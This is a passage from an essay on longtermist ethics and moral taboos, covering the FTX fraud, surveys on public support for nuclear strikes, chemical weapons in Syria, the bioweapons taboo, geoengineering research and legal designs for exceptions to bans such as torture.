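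Defenders answer that longtermists need not be consequentialists. *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review critical of MacAskill's longtermism, describes effective altruism, the movement to which he and Ord belong, as a "bounded altruism" that respects other people's rights. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *The Precipice* says that Bostrom is not a consequentialist and that the dilemma is not unique to existential risk. One could equally imagine doing something horrendous to innocent people to spare trillions of farmed animals from suffering.

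These replies show that a longtermist can consistently condemn atrocities, as Greaves and MacAskill do in the later version of their paper. The comparison with farmed animals is less reassuring, because longtermists present their huge numbers as serious estimates, not as part of an imaginary case. People can also misuse a theory without understanding its exceptions. Cremer and Kemp do not accuse most longtermists of wanting to justify abhorrent acts, but point out that Marx never intended communism to justify brutal dictatorships either. Their warning is about what might happen, and neither they nor Torres can point to a mass atrocity that longtermists have committed.

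Crary (2023) makes a different criticism, that longtermism diverts attention from present misery. This could be true even if no longtermist ever broke a constraint.

### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt after billions of dollars of its customers' money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. He was a prominent effective altruist, and FTX had funded work on existential risk. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

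The headline of Vice's *OK, WTF Is Longtermism* blamed longtermist ideology for the collapse. Some evidence suggests that consequentialist reasoning played a part. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think that rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. But hiding losses with other people's money is common in financial fraud, and after the collapse Bankman-Fried told a journalist that some of his public talk about ethics had been a game played for reputation. *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) instead asks how far exchanges of favours between Bankman-Fried and the movement's intellectuals had helped the fraud.

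MacAskill had been an unpaid adviser to FTX's charitable fund. In *A personal statement on FTX*, he wrote that effective altruists should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning, and warned that "if you think that you're the exception, you're duping yourself." He admitted that he had considered worries about the misuse of the movement's ideas to be speculative, and had probably been wrong. Whatever Bankman-Fried's motive, earlier written warnings against such reasoning did not prevent the fraud.

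### When the evidence is strong and shared

The argument from error depends on people being bad at recognising when a forbidden act is necessary. If better evidence cut the false alarm rate in the first example from 5 per cent to 0.01 per cent, people who decided to act would be right about 99 per cent of the time. The unilateralist's curse also disappears if everyone able to act has examined the evidence and agrees. A consequentialist would then have no reason to hold back, except perhaps the precedent the act would set.

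In a discussion of *Astronomical Cake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant says that nobody but Kant would refuse to tell a lie if humanity's entire future depended on it. Many people would also accept breaking a treaty to stop an asteroid that every observatory can see. Fewer would accept killing a million innocent people, even if the evidence were just as good, so the objection to killing cannot rest entirely on the risk of error.

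It matters who shares the evidence. Many officials and experts believed that India faced disaster, but the poor people whom the police rounded up had no say in the policy. Wide agreement was also no substitute for testing the forecast or showing that sterilization would help.

India's campaign against smallpox, which peaked in the same decade, rested on much stronger evidence. The disease was killing people at the time, and long experience had shown that the vaccine worked. The historian Paul Greenough has described how vaccinators sometimes broke into homes and vaccinated people by force. India recorded its last case of ordinary transmission in May 1975. Critics of this use of force have to argue that persuasion would have worked as well or that people had a right to refuse, since they can hardly say that the vaccinators misjudged the disease or the vaccine.

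## What taboos prevent, and how exceptions to them are written

India's smallpox vaccinators had good evidence, but most people who want to break a prohibition believe they have good evidence too. A rule that allows exceptions for strong evidence therefore leads to an argument whenever someone thinks they have it. A taboo can prevent that argument, because hardly anyone is willing to propose the act.

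### Not having to win the argument

In April 1972, while discussing how to hit North Vietnam harder, President Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he would rather use the nuclear bomb. Kissinger replied that this would "just be too much", without estimating the casualties or predicting the Soviet response. Nixon may not have meant it, but the exchange shows that people can uphold a taboo with very little argument.

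Suppose instead that leaders considered a nuclear strike on its merits in every crisis, and that its supporters had a 3 per cent chance of winning each time. Over 40 crises, the chance that they would win at least once is

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70, or about 70 per cent.

A taboo lowers this figure by making the argument rarer, even if nobody reasons any better. But it may also keep people from considering the act on the rare occasion when it would be right.

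The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied the reactions that keep people from considering such options. In an experiment they published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. When the choice was between two dying children, they thought better of him for taking his time. Tetlock calls the choice between a life and money a taboo trade-off, and the choice between two lives a tragic one. He also found that people object less to a taboo trade-off if someone redescribes it as a tragic one, for example by pointing out that the money could save other patients.

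Proposals to prevent extinction are already tragic trade-offs, since they weigh lives against other lives. The outrage that stops people from selling a child's life for money may therefore do little to stop such proposals. But Baum also proposed trading one danger to human life for another, and Zanders was still furious, so disgust at a particular weapon can persist even when the choice is presented as one between lives.

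### What the survey experiments found

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested whether Americans regard nuclear weapons as unthinkable by asking them about a strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. When nuclear and conventional missiles were equally likely to destroy it, fewer than one in five people preferred the nuclear ones. When the nuclear missiles were twice as likely to succeed, about half did. They concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

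In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino then made the target a city. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a mock news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can invade, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to make Iran surrender. One group read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, another about one that would kill 2 million, and a third about a conventional strike that would kill 100,000. The table combines figures from the researchers' later summary, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Washington Monthly, and Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

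| Strike | Preferred it to the invasion | Would approve if the president ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 56% | About 60% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | Almost half | 60% |
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% | About 60% |

The nuclear and conventional strikes that kill 100,000 people differ only in the weapon, so the 11-point gap in support measures how much the word "nuclear" deterred people. This aversion is real but far weaker than a taboo should be. The prohibition on killing civilians was no stronger, since a twentyfold increase in deaths reduced support only from 56 per cent to a little under half.

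Many respondents did not regard the victims as innocent. According to Stanford News, a large majority of those who favoured the nuclear strike thought the Iranian people were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government. Anscombe would have called nearly all of those Iranians innocent. War on the Rocks suggests that hatred of Iran in particular may explain some of the support. If so, fewer respondents might have supported a strike on another country.

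Later experiments tested whether the result was limited to Americans or to wars their own country was fighting. Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks*, surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel and found that support falls as more civilians die. Joshua Schwartz (2024) tested a prediction in NSC 68, the American policy paper of 1950, that foreigners would condemn a nuclear war more than Americans would. He asked Americans and Indians about nuclear strikes by their own government and by friendly ones. He reports in Lawfare that they supported a foreign country's strike as much as their own, with support between 37 and 54 per cent. If this is right, a government that used nuclear weapons might meet less outrage among its allies than Tannenwald's account suggests. But none of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, so his respondents did not have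 to consider retaliation.

In the newest experiment, far more people supported a nuclear strike when they were told to expect heavy American losses. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, gave 2,957 American adults versions of the Iran scenario in the autumn of 2024. When American deaths were not mentioned, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the ground war. When respondents were told to expect 40,000 American deaths, 50 per cent did. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. More than a fifth of respondents would have used either bomb to save 100 soldiers, although they were told America would win the war anyway. People who favoured harsh punishment in other contexts, such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to choose a nuclear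 strike.

Slovic and colleagues then showed everyone both strikes together. Total support for using a nuclear weapon rose among people who had previously seen only the larger strike. Some who had rejected killing 2 million people accepted killing 100,000 once it looked like the lesser evil. Among people who had first seen the smaller strike, total support hardly changed, going from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent.

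Anyone who argues for an extreme measure also compares it to something much worse, as Zanders did in his parody. The comparison misled people in the survey because they could have refused both strikes and continued the ground war.

These surveys understate how much a taboo keeps people from even thinking of using nuclear weapons, because the researchers suggested the option to people who might not have thought of it themselves. They also questioned ordinary citizens, who would not have to give the order or live with its consequences. The evidence supports Sagan and Valentino's narrower conclusion that public opinion would probably not stop a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons in a desperate war.

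### The cost of weakening a taboo

Breaking a taboo once may make it easier to break again. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic use of some weapon is 0.1 per cent a year, and that a breach raises it to 0.2 per cent for 50 years. The chance of at least one such use is then

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent without the breach, and

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent with it.

The breach adds about 4.6 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophic use, and the measure has to prevent more harm than this causes. If a catastrophic use would kill 100 million people, the added risk amounts to an expected 4.6 million deaths. If we count only people now alive, the measure would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points to offset those deaths. If one catastrophic use in ten would lead to extinction, the breach adds 0.46 percentage points to the risk of extinction. A measure that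 otherwise lowered that risk from 2 to 1.9 per cent would then raise it overall.

The result also depends on whether the taboo recovers. If the yearly risk returned to 0.1 per cent after ten years, the breach would add a little under 1 percentage point instead of 4.6.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

Syria's civil war is the best recent evidence of what happens to a taboo after a government breaks it. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The American government counted 1,429 dead, though other estimates were lower. President Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, threatened to bomb Syria. He then accepted a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

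The attacks continued. The Global Public Policy Institute counted more than 300 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019, most of them with chlorine. After sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, the United States fired missiles at Syria, and it did so again with Britain and France in 2018. In 2021 the Convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote.

Other governments have apparently broken the taboo since 2013. Assassins killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader with a nerve agent in 2017, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury the next year. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops. Nobody can show that Syria's example led to these attacks. No state besides Syria is known to have used nerve agents on a battlefield since 2013, so the taboo weakened but did not collapse.

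One reason may be that the Syrian government always denied what it had done and never argued that the prohibition was wrong. A government that replaced its nuclear arsenal with biological weapons would have to defend them openly, or they would not deter anyone. This could do more lasting damage to the prohibition than a secret attack. Baum had conceded that lifting the stigma might be more dangerous than nuclear winter.

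Michelle Bentley, a professor of international relations, argued in her 2016 book on Syria and the chemical weapons taboo that politicians exploited the taboo, and that concentrating on chemical weapons distorted their response to the war. Conventional weapons killed the great majority of the several hundred thousand people who died in the war. A taboo against one method of killing can make other methods look more acceptable.

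### How the taboo on biological weapons works

Bentley thinks the taboo on biological weapons deserves more attention from governments. In her chapter *The Biological Weapons Taboo*, from *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (ed. Paxton, 2024), she identifies three parts of a taboo. People are disgusted by the forbidden thing, stigmatise anyone who wants it, and treat it as an exceptional danger (she calls this fetishization). Disease lends itself to all three because it is invisible, works inside the body and may spread to anyone.

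Sceptics reply that states avoid biological weapons because they are hard to use and contagious ones could infect the attacker's own side. Bentley answers that other analysts think the weapons would be effective, so impracticality can't fully explain why states don't use them, but this shows only that experts disagree about how well they would work. Her better evidence comes from the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention. James Leonard, an American ambassador, said the United States wanted to get a norm "on the books", and the treaty calls the use of these weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind".

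Most current policy tries to make biological weapons not worth using, for instance by making attacks easier to trace. Bentley compares this with firefighting, and argues that a strong enough taboo would remove the desire for the weapons in the first place. She wants governments to teach officials about the taboo, write it into more agreements and punish states that break it. She considers relying on the taboo alone, but only as a thought experiment.

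The historical record supports a weaker version of her view. A study cited in Paxton's collection found that 23 countries had, or probably had, biological weapons programmes at some time between 1915 and 2015, and that most had ended them by the time they joined the Convention. But the Soviet programme lasted about 60 years and continued in secret after the Soviet Union joined. The taboo gave the Soviet Union a reason to hide its weapons but was not enough to make it give them up.

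The horror of biological weapons may also make them attractive, as Edwards worried. In Paxton's collection, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley quotes a 1999 memo in which al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention" to biological weapons by repeatedly worrying about how easily people could make them. This is a reason for officials to call the weapons repugnant without also calling them cheap and easy to make.

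### When a taboo blocks research

Most climate scientists long treated research on cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight as taboo, partly because they feared that politicians would use it as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. In August 2006 the chemist Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay calling for research into releasing sulphur in the stratosphere from aircraft or balloons. The sulphur would form tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this in 1991 and cooled the world by about 0.5°C the following year.

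Crutzen wanted to clean the air without making the planet hotter. Sulphur pollution near the ground kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, but it also reflects sunlight and offsets some of the warming from greenhouse gases. Sulphur lasts only about a week in the lower atmosphere but a year or two in the stratosphere, so releasing a much smaller amount there could provide the same cooling. Crutzen would have preferred governments to cut greenhouse gas emissions enough to make this unnecessary, but he called that "a pious wish".

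Some colleagues had urged Crutzen not to publish his essay. The journal printed several commentaries beside it, including one by Ralph Cicerone, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who supported research but wanted scientists to hold back from large experiments. In a 2017 article, Crutzen and his colleague Mark Lawrence asked whether breaking the taboo had been a moral hazard or a moral imperative.

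The best argument for breaking the taboo is what researchers have since learned. Their models suggest that the method could cool the planet but would change rainfall, and that if governments suddenly stopped after many years, the warming it had masked would return within a decade or two. In 2013 Baum and two colleagues described how a war or pandemic that interrupted the cooling could become a double catastrophe. Without this research, a government frightened by a series of deadly heatwaves might have tried the method without knowing the danger of stopping.

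Opponents argue that research makes the technology more likely to be used, because it creates experts and companies with an interest in it. In 2022 a group of scholars called for an international agreement against using it, which would also end public funding and outdoor experiments. They doubt that the world could govern the method fairly, since any choice of temperature would suit some countries better than others. Another fear is that research would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Surveys have mostly found little sign of this among the public, but oil companies and governments might react differently. Emissions rose after 2006, but they were already rising before then, so the trend doesn't show whether research had this effect.

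The taboo is now much weaker, though people still disagree sharply. Objections from the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe, helped stop a Harvard balloon test in Sweden in 2021, and Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, committed about £57 million to studying ways to cool the planet, including small outdoor experiments. The same year, Florida made it a crime to release substances into the air to alter the weather or the intensity of sunlight. A private company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop cooling technology. As of 2026, no treaty is devoted to the subject, and no government has announced that it is cooling the planet this way.

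A research taboo mostly restrains people who care about their reputations. In 2022 an American entrepreneur released sulphur from balloons in Mexico without asking anyone, while Harvard's scientists were still consulting advisers. This is an argument for open research, but it does not apply to every forbidden technology. Scientists can learn a great deal about reflecting sunlight from computer models, whereas making a more dangerous pathogen to study it produces much of what an attacker would need.

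### A ban with no exceptions

If a society wants to keep a prohibition but fears that obeying it could sometimes be disastrous, it has to decide whether to write an exception, and how. Under the 1984 UN Convention against Torture, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war and public emergency, can justify torture. An official ordered to torture someone can therefore refuse without working out how serious the emergency is.

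This leaves no lawful option in the threshold deontologist's case of the nuclear device hidden in a city. It also encourages governments to argue about what counts as torture. In August 2002 the US Justice Department advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. The American government never claimed an exception to the ban, because under its own definition it did not need one. In March 2003, CIA interrogators waterboarded one prisoner 183 times. The department withdrew the advice in 2004.

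### Emergency powers with some rights exempt

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a government to suspend some rights during a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government must officially proclaim the emergency, tell the other member states which rights it has suspended and why, suspend them only as far as the situation strictly requires, and not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It may never suspend certain rights, including freedom from torture and slavery and the right not to be killed arbitrarily.

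The right to privacy is not on the protected list, so a government could suspend it during an emergency. This distinction suits extreme measures, since being watched for a month harms a person less than being tortured. However, the government itself proclaims the emergency, and the UN committee that reviews its decision cannot force it to change that decision. Emergencies can also last for decades, as Egypt's did from 1981 until 2012. An emergency declared over an existential risk might never end, like the one Walzer saw in deterrence.

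### Permission from a collective body

A rule can instead require approval before anyone acts. For example, the Security Council would have to authorise a nuclear mission against an asteroid. But the approving body may block a necessary act, as a permanent member of the Council could by using its veto.

A body that reviews requests for exceptions may approve nearly all of them. The secret American court that authorises surveillance of suspected foreign agents rejected about a dozen of some 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its defenders say that officials withdrew or changed weak applications beforehand. Outsiders could not check this, because the court heard only the government's side and kept its decisions secret.

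Governments that obtain permission may also exceed it. In March 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO kept bombing until Muammar Gaddafi's government fell. Russia and China, which had abstained, complained that NATO had gone beyond the resolution, and they then vetoed several resolutions on Syria. Exceeding a permission can therefore make the next exception harder to obtain, even when it is needed.

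### Breaking the ban and answering for it

Another option is to keep the ban and decide afterwards whether to excuse someone who broke it. Israel's Supreme Court did this in September 1999. The security service had been shaking suspects violently, tying them in painful positions and depriving them of sleep, and it argued that it needed these methods to find hidden bombs. The court ruled that the service had no authority to use such methods. But it added that an interrogator prosecuted for using force to save lives might be able to plead necessity, a defence in Israeli criminal law. The government could not use that defence to authorise force in advance.

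The interrogator should then break the law only if he is confident enough to risk prison. This works only if prison is a real possibility. Within weeks, Israel's attorney general issued guidelines on when he might decline to prosecute. These gave interrogators some of the advance assurance the court had tried to withhold. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had brought the case, later reported that well over a thousand complaints against the service's interrogators had led to almost no criminal investigations.

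Walzer's 1973 essay on dirty hands considered a similar case, in which a politician orders the torture of a rebel leader who may know where bombs are hidden. Walzer thought the politician may be right to give the order but has still done something wrong, and that a good person would know this and feel guilty. He thought guilt was not enough. He admired the revolutionaries in a play by Albert Camus who kill an official and accept execution as their punishment. But he admitted that nobody reliably punishes politicians for such acts, and that a country which benefited from the crime is badly placed to punish it.

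The legal scholar Oren Gross proposed in 2003 that officials who break the law in an emergency should have to say so openly, and that the public should then decide whether to forgive or punish them. Openness makes it harder for a secret exception to become routine. But frightened voters may forgive too readily, and the victims may be foreigners who have no vote.

Judging an act afterwards also requires survivors who can judge it. An interrogator who tortured the wrong person can stand trial, and the victim may receive some compensation. But nobody would be left to try a leader whose preventive war ended in human extinction, and a leader who had set up a permanent police state would control the courts.
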